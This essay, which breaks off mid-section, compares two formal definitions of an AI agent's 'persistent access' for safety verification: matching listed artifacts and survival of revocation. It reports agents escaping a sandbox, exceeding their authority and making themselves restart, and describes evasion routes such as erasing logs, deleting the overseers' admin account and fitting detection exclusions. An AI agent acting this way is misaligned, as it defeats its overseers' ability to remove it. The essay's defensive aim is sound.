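# Defining persistent access: access artifacts or survival of revocation

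## What does a definition of persistent access have to do?

In computer security, persistent access is access to a system that outlasts the occasion on which someone gained it. An intruder who steals a password and reads a mailbox has access. That access becomes persistent if the intruder adds a second login key to the account and can still get in after the owner changes the password. Security analysts developed the idea for human intruders, but it applies just as well to AI agents, which are AI systems that run programs, log in to services and edit files on someone's behalf.

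Even an agent doing honest work collects sessions and keys, so its overseers (the people and systems entitled to remove its access) want a rule that forbids dangerous access without forbidding ordinary access. A person can apply such a rule by judgement, but a program can enforce it only if "persistent access" has an exact definition. There are two quite different candidates.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

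Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose one form of this enforcement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees, much as aircraft and nuclear plants must pass rigorous certification. They argue that testing alone can't supply these guarantees because testers may miss a failure. Their design has three components. A world model describes mathematically the system's possible states and how actions change them, where a state is the model's complete description of the system at one moment. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

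Suppose the agent proposes a script that updates a web server. The verifier uses the world model to work out which states the script could lead to, and checks them against the specification. The script runs only if they all pass. Every output of the agent needs this approval before it reaches the world. The agent can stay a black box because the proof concerns what the output does. The guarantee need not be absolute, since a verifier might prove only that the chance of a violation stays below some bound.

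In the simplest case the specification rests on a predicate P, a condition that is true or false of each state, and demands that

P(s) is false for every state s that the agent's actions can reach.

To forbid persistent access, one writes P so that it is true of exactly the states in which the agent has persistent access. The verifier takes P as given, so if P is wrong, even a flawless proof can give a worthless guarantee. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on these methods, Ammann expects this problem to grow as machines take over the search for proofs, because trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

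Writing specifications is also something current methods do badly. Dantas and Nowroozi (2026) reviewed research on language-model agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and Nowroozi found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of a whole task, so for these agents the framework is still only a design.

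### Why forbid a step instead of the harm

Overseers worry about a leftover key only because an agent might later use it to do harm. So why not forbid the harm directly?

Persistent access is worth defining partly because harm is so hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree, and note that judging whether even a piece of advice is harmful could require a very detailed model of the world. Models of how AI systems affect their surroundings are still hard to build, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The inside of a computer system is easier to specify because accounts, keys and scheduled jobs are discrete things, and the system usually keeps records of them. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials among the easy early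 targets, which need no complex specification.

The definition also affects when overseers can act. An agent might use a key months after creating it, well beyond any period of activity a verifier can examine. But the agent creates the key on a machine the overseers can inspect at the time, so prohibiting its creation lets them act while it is still easy to do so.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other members of a council on the future of AI argue for prohibitions on observable behaviour. They write that such a red line should be "well-defined and measurable". Their examples include a ban on breaking into computer systems, in part because unauthorised access undermines human control. They concede that some of their other examples fail this standard. For instance, whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the person asking already knows.

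A looser way to act early is to predict the risk. *JANUS* (2026) trains a guard model to anticipate delayed risks from the first part of an agent's run and intervene before the unsafe action. Across four benchmarks, attacks succeeded less often with the guard, and the agents' useful work was preserved. But a proof needs a predicate, meaning a precisely defined condition, and the guard's predictions don't provide one.

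The drawback of the early step is that it is a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies diverge from what they stand for once something optimises against them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If an agent trying to finish a task is blocked from one form of access, it may well find another that the predicate overlooks. The wording of the predicate therefore matters a great deal.

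### Two definitions, both already in use

An access artifact is a recorded item that can give access, such as a credential, key, session token, account or scheduled job. On the artifact test, access is persistent if the state contains a listed access artifact. Someone draws up the list in advance, and the verifier checks the state for matches.

On the survival test, access is persistent if the agent's control would outlast the overseers' attempts to revoke it. Control here means the ability to affect the system, by whatever route. The verifier has to determine what would happen if the overseers tried to remove the agent, and a formal version of the test must specify which attempts they can make and how long they have. The framework permits this kind of test because Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include counterfactual queries.

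Security practice already uses both ideas, at different levels. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' behaviour into tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". Persistence is a tactic, and MITRE defines it by what the access withstands. Intruders use it to keep their access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions that could cut off their access".

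MITRE's definition doesn't mention keys or accounts. Those appear in the list of techniques under it, which had 23 entries in January 2026. Much of the list reads like an inventory of access artifacts: extra login keys on a server, newly created accounts, scheduled jobs, and stolen credentials for existing accounts. But some entries describe techniques that don't let anyone in. Under Power Settings, intruders may impair a machine's ability to hibernate, reboot or shut down, and under Exclusive Control, they shut out rival intruders. These techniques are on the list because they help intruders keep access they already have, which makes sense only if the list is based on the definition rather than on a set of access artifacts.

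The definition also carries over to other domains better than the list does. MITRE defines persistence in almost the same words for industrial control systems, but the techniques listed there include altered controller programs and passwords that manufacturers build into devices. MITRE's *Persistence* entry for attacks on AI systems repeats the wording about restarts and changed credentials, but its typical artifacts are poisoned training data and manipulated models. The main catalogue also keeps growing. It had 96 techniques at its public release in May 2015, according to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*. The October 2026 version had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Some of that growth reflects wider scope, since the early catalogue dealt mainly with Windows, but anyone who bases an artifact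 test on such a list should expect to keep revising the test.

MITRE wrote its definition for analysts, and a verifier could not use it unchanged. The phrase "other interruptions" is open-ended. The definition also includes restarts, which may clear an intruder from memory but aren't attempts to remove anyone. And it depends on what the adversary is trying to do, which no file on the machine records. The survival test keeps the core of the definition, drops the reference to the adversary's aims, and limits the interruptions to actions the overseers can take.

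### Four requirements

A usable definition should produce few misses and few false alarms, and a machine should be able to apply it by looking only a bounded distance ahead. These requirements conflict, so the choice between the two tests is not obvious.

A miss is a state that passes a test even though the overseers could not end the agent's control. Misses are especially harmful here because agents can find them without anyone intending it. OpenAI describes a long-running model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Other instructions in the task were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, so that it could post there. Dantas and Nowroozi studied agents that carry out transactions with software tools, and found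 that a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks without an error or a safety breach, because they found unsafe ways around the block. Neither case concerns persistent access itself, but in both, agents got around a prohibition that covered some routes and left others open. Strom and colleagues similarly say that their own catalogue is not a checklist, and that defenders often cannot know in advance all the ways to carry out a given technique.

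A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a test calls a state persistent although the overseers could end the agent's control. Valid accounts are hard to classify because intruders use them to persist and legitimate users rely on them every day. Strom and colleagues therefore think that the use of an account should rarely trigger an alert without further context. False alarms are a bigger problem for an agent's verifier, which blocks the action instead of just notifying an analyst. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A definition of that kind produces more false alarms but fewer misses. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the agent's work. An agent that sets up servers could not do its job if every new key counted as a violation.

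Both kinds of error are judged by whether the overseers could in fact end the agent's control. This standard favors the survival test, which checks the same thing, but less than it might seem. The verifier applies either test to a world model, so the survival test will also miss cases if the model omits a route into the system or wrongly assumes that the overseers' removal tool will work.

A machine must also be able to compute the verdict. A predicate such as "more access than the task reasonably needs" might serve a human reviewer well, but a verifier can't evaluate it. The artifact test needs only the current state and a list of artifacts, while the survival test needs a model of what the overseers can do and how the system responds. The number of possible sequences of actions and responses can grow very quickly.

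A definition that looks ahead has to bound two lengths. The action horizon is the number of the agent's own steps that the verifier examines. The revocation window is the time overseers are given to end the agent's control. One reason to keep both short is that errors in the world model accumulate. In a simple case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covering n steps then justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

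They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or else shut down or move to a safe mode. People disagree about how short that time can safely be. But the arrangement depends on the overseers being able to end the agent's access when the time is up, so a short time limit makes the definition of persistent access more important.

### A system small enough to check by hand

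The two tests are easier to compare on a system with very few parts. Let one user account contain at most three items:

- **S**, a live session: an open connection through which the agent can act at once.
- **K**, a key: a stored credential with which the agent could open a session later.
- **J**, a scheduled job: a small program that the system runs automatically, and that recreates K whenever K is missing.

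A state is any subset of these items. Each item is present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, from the empty set to {S, K, J}.

In each round of removal, the overseers choose one item to remove, and then the job runs if it is still there. The agent adds nothing once removal has begun. This assumption simplifies the example but favors the overseers, since a real agent holding K could use it to open a new session. The table shows the state at the end of a round for each possible removal.

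| State at the start | After removing S | After removing K | After removing J |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | – | – | – |
| {S} | empty | – | – |
| {K} | – | empty | – |
| {J} | – | – | empty |
| {S, K} | {K} | {S} | – |
| {S, J} | {K, J} | – | {S} |
| {K, J} | – | {K, J} | {K} |
| {S, K, J} | {K, J} | {S, K, J} | {S, K} |

The row for {K, J} shows the job's effect. If the overseers delete the key, the job puts it back before the round ends, so the round is wasted. In the row for {S, J}, there is no key at the start, but closing the session gives the job time to make one.

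In a variant of the system, the overseers can also suspend the whole account. This disables the session, the key and the job together, so the system moves from any state to the empty one in a single round. Suspension also halts any legitimate work that depends on the account, an effect the model leaves out. Both versions have the same eight states and differ only in the overseers' options.

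## How does a check for access artifacts work, and where does it fail?

In the eight-state account, the artifact test only has to check whether the account holds a session, key or job that the agent can use. A real system holds thousands of items of many types, most of them unrelated to the agent, so the test needs a fuller definition.

### Matching a state against a catalogue

Let C be a catalogue, meaning a finite list of artifact types such as "login key", "user account" and "scheduled job". The artifact test is the predicate

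A(s) is true if the state s contains an item whose type is in C and which the agent can use.

The check counts only keys the agent can use, because a server may store keys for hundreds of people. Typically the server keeps the public half of a login key and the owner keeps the secret half, so the agent can use the key only if it has the secret half. The state must therefore record what the agent holds as well as what is on the server. If the overseers can't tell what the agent holds, the cautious choice is to assume it holds every secret it has had a chance to read.

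Some artifacts work only when all their parts are present. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (Raesa, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses Windows Management Instrumentation, an administration feature of Windows. It consists of three stored objects: a filter that specifies an event, a consumer that specifies what to run, and a binding that connects them. A catalogue entry for this artifact should require all three, since a filter alone runs nothing.

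The plain test has an awkward consequence. If sessions are in the catalogue, the agent violates the specification as soon as it logs in to start work. A variant with a stricter condition avoids this by comparing the state with a baseline s₀, recorded before the task:

B(s) is true if s contains an item that is not in s₀, whose type is in C and which the agent can use.

The check counts only additions, so it doesn't flag a legitimate session that was already open. The comparison has to cover the contents of items as well as their names, or an agent could overwrite an old key with its own under the same label. It also has to cover whatever an item runs, because an agent can change what a scheduled job does by editing the script that the job calls.

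The check doesn't flag anything in the baseline, so the baseline has to be trustworthy. Raesa and colleagues begin their method with a baseline, a set of tables listing a machine's recent activity and persistent configurations. But they designed the method for machines with a suspected intrusion, so the intruder's artifacts may be in the tables from the start. They also assume that the intruder has administrator rights but has not tampered with the records behind the tables. An agent's overseers can get a more trustworthy baseline by recording it before the task and storing it where the agent can't write.

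### The case for checking a single state

The artifact test needs only one state and no model of the overseers. A positive result also comes with its own evidence, since a reviewer can look up the offending key and confirm that it exists. Raesa and colleagues make this a design goal for intrusion detection, treating a detection as complete only when it includes artifacts that someone can check independently.

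For similar reasons, *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control over an agent by observable effects. Loss of control occurs if, at some step, the agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action changes the externally observable state, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that only considers a forbidden action, or attempts one and fails, does not meet the definition. Ying and colleagues wanted an auditable label that would come out the same every time and require no guess about the model's reasoning. In two experiments of 250 runs each, a language model that judged the runs without seeing these labels agreed with all 500. However, the runs took place in a simulation whose complete state was available to the labelling program, and few real systems provide that.

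The two definitions don't cover all the same cases, because Ying and colleagues judge each action against what the operator authorised, while the artifact test checks what is present in the state. In one of their tasks, agents were forbidden to grant a privileged role but did so in 20% of runs. The artifact test would flag this only if the agent itself could use the role.

Their results also suggest why it helps to leave intent out. Every task was legitimate, and nobody gave the agents malicious instructions. Across ten types of task, the agents broke a limit on their authority in 62% of runs when a summary of their earlier work omitted those limits, and in none when the limits stayed visible. An agent could similarly leave access behind without planning to persist.

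*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI agent copied itself across a contained network. In two runs, the agent arranged for its copy to restart automatically, once through the machine's service manager and once through a scheduled task. The experimenters had neither requested nor rewarded this. Any reasonable catalogue of access artifacts would include both mechanisms, so the check would catch both cases without anyone having to determine why the agent did it.

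### Seven flags out of eight

If the catalogue in the small example contains sessions, keys and scheduled jobs, the plain test flags seven of the eight states and passes only the empty one. Three of the flagged states, {S}, {K} and {J}, each hold a single item that the overseers could remove in one round. These three are false alarms if the overseers have time for at least one round.

The artifact test gives the same answers in the variant where the overseers can suspend the whole account, because its answers don't depend on the overseers. In that variant, one action clears every state, so all seven flags are false alarms.

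The results for the baseline variant depend on what was in the account before the task:

| Baseline | States that pass | Number of states flagged |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | 7 |
| {S} | empty, {S} | 6 |
| {K, J} | empty, {K}, {J}, {K, J} | 4 |

The last row shows how a bad baseline can cause a miss. The state {K, J} passes because both items were there at the start, but overseers who have time for only one removal and cannot suspend the account could not end the agent's control from that state.

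### Control without a listed item

The check can also miss persistent access when the baseline is clean, because an agent can affect a system without holding anything on the list. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file although he has no permission. His authority depends on how the permissions are arranged and on how Alice behaves.

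In a mailing-list discussion among Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Karp gives a case closer to an AI agent's situation. Someone has permission to call a service, which updates a database in response. That person has authority to update the database without needing a database password. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes definitions of permission and authority within a small formal programming language.

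The artifact test mostly detects permissions, but control is much closer to authority than to permission. Suppose the small account also has a maintenance service, installed by someone else, that runs any script placed in a certain folder, and that the folder accepts uploads from outside. The overseers close the session and delete the job and the key. The state now passes the test, but the agent can still run programs in the account by uploading a script.

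Often an agent doesn't need an arrangement this elaborate. Miller and Shapiro point out that on ordinary operating systems, a program runs with all the authority of the person who starts it, so a solitaire game could search its owner's email. An AI agent running under someone's account is in much the same position and needs no credential of its own. A list of keys and accounts would also miss access through malicious code inside a device's own software, such as the implant that intruders placed in Cisco firewalls.

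A check can catch many indirect routes while still reading only one state. It draws a graph of which programs may contact which others, then looks for a path from the agent to the thing it should not affect. Miller and Shapiro explain that if no path exists, the check reliably shows that the agent cannot affect that thing. If a path exists, the agent might still be unable to affect it, because a program along the way might not cooperate. The analysis does not cover covert channels, which leak information by unintended means.

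An artifact test that used the graph instead of a list would miss far less. But the method treats every program as hostile, and ordinary machines have so many connections between programs that the test would probably flag almost any agent with useful access. Miller and Shapiro get tighter bounds by taking the behaviour of some programs into account, but a verifier would then need a model of those programs, which would make the test much less simple.

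### Listed items without lasting control

The check raises a false alarm when an item is present but gives no lasting control. The mistake behind such alarms is what the political theorist Peter Morriss calls the "vehicle fallacy", which reduces power to the resources through which someone exercises it. Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, illustrates the fallacy with the United States in Vietnam, where military superiority did not amount to power. Lukes regards power as a capacity and resources as only a clue to who has it.

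A login key is a vehicle in this sense. It may belong to a disabled account, fit a machine that the agent can't reach, or work until the overseers delete it a minute later. The condition that the agent can use the item rules out the first two cases but not the third.

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents restricted access to test machines and asked them to make that access last, in 203 tasks. The best performer under the standard setup, GPT-5.6-sol, produced a well-formed artifact in 74.9% of tasks, counting the best of three attempts. The artifact worked in only 48.3% of tasks. Often an agent had written a valid configuration file that the operating system never adopted. A check that only matched files against a catalogue would have flagged many of these artifacts even though they didn't work.

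Revocation accounted for very little of the loss. The artifact still worked in 46.3% of tasks after the evaluators revoked the agent's original credentials, and in 44.8% after restarts and reboots. But the evaluators applied a fixed series of disruptions and did not search for the artifact and delete it, which overseers would do, so these results don't establish that a working artifact nearly always gives lasting control.

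Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that the vehicle fallacy is always a fallacy. He argues that power can be reduced to resources if the resources are measured relationally. The power that money gives someone, for instance, depends on how much money others have. A defender of the artifact test could similarly rate a key by comparing it with the overseers' means of disabling it. This seems right, but it would bring the artifact test close to a survival test, because it requires a description of what the overseers can do, which the artifact test was supposed to avoid.

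### What the false-alarm figures measure

Here, an artifact test raises a false alarm when it flags an agent whose control the overseers could have ended. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often this happens. Security researchers usually define a false alarm differently, as one triggered by harmless activity, but a harmless job may be hard to remove and a malicious one easy. Their figures still give some idea of how well the presence of an artifact separates dangerous cases from ordinary ones.

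On Apple computers, checking for access artifacts hardly helps to distinguish malware from benign software. *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) found persistence mechanisms in 3% of malicious programs and 3.7% of benign ones, so a check that treated any such mechanism as a sign of malware would have flagged a larger share of the benign programs. Login items, which open a program when the user logs in, were about equally common in both groups, but another mechanism appeared in 588 malicious programs and only 41 benign ones. A check limited to the types of artifact that best separate the two groups would work better.

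*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tested three scanners on hooks, which are commands that an AI agent's software runs automatically at set points in its work. Together, the scanners missed 47.5% of 40 malicious sets of hook files and raised no false alarms on 40 harmless sets. The harmless sets were artificial and low in risk, and with only 40 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.8%. The scanners also checked for malicious behaviour in general, not specifically for persistence.

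The most detailed figures on persistence itself are slightly older and come from *Accurate and Scalable Detection and Investigation of Cyber Persistence Threats* (Liu, Shoaib and colleagues, 2024). The paper tests public collections of persistence rules on activity logs from five datasets, which contained 12 real or emulated persistence attacks, and compares the results with those of its own three-stage detector. The table shows totals across the five datasets.

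| Rules | False alarms | Attacks missed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 21,620 | 7 |
| Sigma | 161,659 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, stage 1: someone sets up an artifact | 96,997 | 0 |
| Stage 2: a remote connection follows from it | 344 | 0 |
| Stage 3: ranking by other signs of attack | 56 | 0 |

These are counts of alerts, not rates, and they probably overstate the problem for a test that reads states. Sigma has many near-duplicate rules for the same technique, and a log can record many events for one artifact, whereas a state contains the artifact once. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues set the cut-off at the lowest score that any real attack received.

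Even so, the drop between stages 1 and 2 is very large. Liu and colleagues achieved it by ignoring each artifact until they could trace a remote connection back to it, and most artifacts never led to one. An agent's verifier can't do this, because it would have to wait until the agent had used an artifact to get back in. Lukes calls equating power with its use the "exercise fallacy", a companion to the vehicle fallacy. An unused key still gives the agent access, and the overseers want to know about the key before the agent uses it.

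### Optimising against a fixed list

The Elastic and Sigma rows show a trade-off between narrow and broad rules. Elastic's rules were very specific, and one exempted every program in two standard Windows folders, where most programs are installed. Elastic's rules produced far fewer false alarms than Sigma's but missed more than half of the 12 attacks. Sigma's rules missed none, which might suggest that a broad enough catalogue would prevent misses.

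However, those attacks were fixed in advance. The test is more likely to miss an agent that can try again, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Suppose there are 100 ways to keep access and the catalogue covers 95 of them. If an agent picks one at random, the test catches it 95% of the time. But if the agent picks again at random each time the verifier rejects its plan, the chance that it finds an unlisted way within n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% for 14 attempts and 95% for 59.

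Training can have a similar effect if it rewards the agent for plans that pass, because the agent will come to favour routes that the catalogue omits. A low miss rate measured on ordinary behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the check will catch an agent that has had many attempts or much training against the same catalogue. Overseers can slow the process by limiting retries and investigating repeated rejections.

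Defenders of the artifact test reply that the catalogue doesn't have to stay fixed. It can start out broad, and its maintainers can add new routes as they discover them. MITRE's catalogue already had 99 persistence techniques and sub-techniques when Liu and colleagues counted them, and known intruder groups had used only about half. On this view, to evade the test, an agent would have to find a route that neither intruders nor the people who study them had thought of.

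The reply has some force, but maintainers add rules only after someone has noticed a gap, and rule collections don't simply grow more complete. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the history of 6,859 detection rules in two public collections. Maintainers changed the logic of about 56% of them. Roughly a quarter to a third of the rules went back and forth between wider coverage and fewer false alarms, without settling.

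False alarms can also lead to lasting gaps in a check. When a rule raises too many, its maintainers typically add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to the Sigma rules and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them only 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. A program without special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by using a suitable filename. The study covers rules for all kinds of attack, but a check for access artifacts that blocked an agent's ordinary work would create the same pressure to add exclusions, and an agent could learn to fit them.

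An agent's overseers can often design its environment, which gives them an advantage over most corporate security teams. They can close most routes instead of listing them all. When Chen and colleagues switched on defences such as signature checks and limits on what the system would admit, agents succeeded in only 5.5% to 13.3% of the 128 tasks that had them. In a closed environment with few ways in, a short catalogue could cover every route in the world model. This approach suits an agent that edits documents better than one that sets up servers, because setting up servers creates new routes.

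## What does it mean for control to survive revocation?

Under the survival test, access is persistent, roughly, if the overseers can't be sure of ending it. The result therefore depends on what the overseers can do, whereas the artifact test gives the same result whether they can delete a stray key within a minute or have lost the password to their own server. A verifier needs a more exact definition, and how it is made exact can change which states count as persistent.

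### Building the definition

The verifier first needs a condition c that is true in states where the agent has control. It is better to define c using a list of effects, such as running a program in the account or changing a file, because listing the routes to control would only recreate the catalogue. Then c is true if the agent has some course of action that would produce a listed effect, provided the overseers did not intervene. This covers the account with the upload folder, where the session, key and job are gone but the agent can still run programs by uploading a script. The list should omit effects that any stranger can produce, such as making a public web server add a line to its log, because if those counted as control, it could never be revoked.

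Next come the moves. A revocation plan π is a rule that tells the overseers which removal action to take next, given what they can observe. A response β is the corresponding rule for the agent's side, which includes anything that reacts on the agent's behalf, such as a scheduled job. Given a starting state s, a plan and a response, the world model yields a run: a sequence of states, one per round, beginning at round 0. The revocation window lasts w rounds. The plan succeeds in a run if c is false at round w and at every round after it. The survival test is then the predicate

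P(s) is true if, for every available plan π, the agent has a response β that leaves it in control at round w or at some later round.

If P(s) is false, at least one plan succeeds against everything the agent can do, so s is a revocable state.

The definition includes the words "or at some later round" because control can come back. If control of the small account meant only holding a session or a key, the agent would seem to have lost it in state {J}, which contains neither, but one round later the job would have recreated the key. A lenient version of the definition lets the overseers keep removing things forever after the window closes, while a strict version counts only plans that stop at round w. The strict version is closer to what people usually mean by having got rid of an intruder.

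Certain success is a lot to ask of real tools. Suppose the command that deletes keys fails one time in 20, at random. Then no number of attempts is sure to work, and every state with a key in it is persistent however long the window. A version with a threshold ε avoids this:

P(s) is true if, for every available plan, some response gives the agent a chance greater than ε of having control at round w or later.

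If ε is 1% and nothing restores the key, the state {K} is persistent when the overseers have time for one attempt, which leaves a 5% chance of failure. It is revocable when they have time for two, which leaves 0.25%. The 0.25% figure assumes that the failures are independent. If the command fails because of a bug, the second attempt will probably fail too.

There is too little evidence about how agents respond to removal to assign probabilities of this kind to their behaviour. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that lists possible behaviours without likelihoods, so that the verifier has to check every one. The survival test treats the agent in the same way. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence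 for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and found that the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The more recent worm experiments show an agent copying itself across a network, but not how often an agent would do so to escape removal.

### What the verdict depends on

The most obvious of the definition's five parameters is the set of removal actions. This set can change from state to state, so an agent can make its access persistent by shrinking the set, without acquiring anything. For example, if the agent deletes the administrator account from which the overseers could have suspended it, an artifact test finds nothing new, but the overseers have lost their best way to remove the agent.

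What the overseers can observe matters almost as much. Suppose they have one round, and the account contains either a session or a key but not both. If they can see which, they remove it and the agent loses access. Otherwise they have to guess. Whether the state {K}, where the account contains only the key, then counts as revocable depends on which kind of ability the definition requires. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes two. The overseers have "objective" ability if some plan works from the actual state, and here "delete the key" does. They have "subjective" ability only if a single plan works from every state they consider possible, and here none does. A specification should use subjective ability, because a plan is of little use to overseers who can't know it is the right one. Under that definition, an agent can also make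 its access persistent by erasing logs.

The third parameter is the set of responses available to the agent. If the world model includes abilities the agent doesn't have, the test raises false alarms. The fourth is the window, and its length is hard to choose.

The last parameter is cost. Without a limit on cost, "switch off the data centre" would nearly always be an available plan. One can give each removal action a cost and allow only plans whose total cost stays within a budget. With a budget, the definition also covers cases where the agent doesn't resist removal. Uuk and colleagues describe "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until oversight becomes impractical. Such an agent may have persistent access because every plan to remove it exceeds the budget.

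Giving the overseers more actions, more observations, a longer window or a larger budget can only reduce the number of persistent states, while giving the agent more responses can only increase it. If the overseers can put the system into any state immediately and without using any budget, almost no states are persistent, except those in which the agent has control through machines the overseers can't reach. If the overseers can do nothing, every state in which the agent has control is persistent, unless that control lapses by itself, as when a session expires within the window. For the small account, these two cases give zero and seven persistent states, respectively.

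One objection to this dependence is that overseers who overstate their own powers can make almost any agent pass the survival test, whereas an artifact test doesn't rely on their honesty or competence. This is probably the definition's main practical weakness. The best remedy is for overseers to rehearse removals and include in the world model only the actions that worked.

### One plan, the best plan or every plan

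Even after all five parameters are fixed, "control survives revocation" can mean three things. Let "β defeats π" mean that the agent, responding according to β, still has control at round w or later.

| Reading | The state is persistent if |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan | some response defeats the overseers' standard plan π₀ |
| Best plan | for every available plan, some response defeats it |
| Every plan | one single response defeats all available plans |

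The fixed-plan reading is the easiest to test, because the overseers can carry out π₀ and see what is left. Chen and colleagues' benchmark in effect used this reading by putting each agent's artifact through a set series of disruptions. The reading is also realistic, since people handling an incident in a hurry tend to follow a written procedure. But an agent can prepare for a procedure it knows about, and the reading counts control as surviving in states that more flexible overseers could clear.

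The predicate P uses the best-plan reading, which lets the agent choose a different response to each plan, whereas the every-plan reading requires one response that works against them all. So any state that is persistent on the every-plan reading is also persistent on the best-plan reading. If π₀ is among the available plans, any state that is persistent on the best-plan reading is also persistent on the fixed-plan reading.

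A verifier can pass a state only by establishing that a successful plan exists, and it can usually construct such a plan and supply it with the proof. This matters because real overseers might not find the best plan themselves. If the overseers can see the whole state, the plan can be a table with one removal action for each state. This result comes from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, which introduces a logic for systems where several parties choose moves.

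In this logic, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩φ means that the overseers O have a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Three further symbols describe time: X means "in the next state", G means "in this state and all later ones", and F means "in this state or some later one". With Xʷ for a row of w X's, the best-plan reading is

s is revocable if ⟨⟨O⟩⟩ Xʷ G ¬c is true at s, and persistent if it is false.

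Strictly, this formula belongs to ATL\*, which extends ATL, because plain ATL requires a strategy symbol before every time symbol. For a window of two rounds, the plain ATL formula is ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬c. The two formulas are equivalent if the overseers can see the whole state.

The older temporal logics that Alur and colleagues build on can express that control ends in every possible run, or that it ends in some run. Neither condition fits revocation. The first is too strong, since control need not end in runs where the overseers do nothing, and the second is too weak, since it holds as long as the agent might leave of its own accord. The railway crossing example from Alur and colleagues has the right form: if a train is on the crossing, the controller can make it leave within one step. "Everyone else" includes more than the opponent, so a colleague who innocently gives the agent a new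 key also counts against the overseers, unless the model rules this out.

The every-plan reading is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ Xʷ F c, where A is the agent. It means that the agent has a strategy that leaves it in control at round w or later, whatever anyone else does. This is equivalent to the best-plan reading when the overseers and the agent are the only players, take turns and see the whole state, because one side always has a winning strategy in such games. The two readings differ when a player must move without seeing what the other side has done.

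Suppose the agent has one key, which it can move between two servers at the start of each round. The overseers then search one server without knowing where the key is, and delete the key if they find it. For any schedule of searches fixed in advance, some sequence of hiding places avoids it, and for any fixed sequence of hiding places, some schedule of searches finds the key. So no plan or response is sure to win. The state is persistent on the best-plan reading but not on the every-plan reading.

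The overseers should toss a coin to decide where to search. Each search then has a 1/2 chance of success wherever the agent hides the key, and the key's chance of surviving w rounds is 1/2ʷ, which falls below 1% at the seventh round. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, give a small abstract game with the same structure, in which neither side has a sure win but a player who chooses at random eventually wins with probability 1. The threshold version of the test should therefore allow randomised plans. With ε at 1% and a window of seven rounds, it then classifies this state as revocable, which seems right. Hidden information also makes the test much harder to compute, and Chatterjee and colleagues show that a winning plan may have to remember earlier observations.

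The agent always wins if it can learn which server the overseers are about to search and move the key in time. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with a process that sets a variable x and an environment that sets a variable y. In the first model, the environment chooses y without seeing the new value of x. In the second, it sees x first. Both models allow exactly the same runs, but only the second lets the environment guarantee that x and y always match. A verifier therefore has to know what each side sees and when, as well as which runs are possible.

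Their treatment of hidden information is too strict for revocation on one point. They exclude formulas that require a player to bring about a condition it cannot observe, because they think such a requirement makes no sense. But overseers who replace every key on a server may well end an agent's control without finding out whether the agent had one.

### Solving the small account

The agent counts as controlling the small account as long as it holds the session S, the key K or the job J. As before, the overseers remove one of these items per round, and at first only the job reacts.

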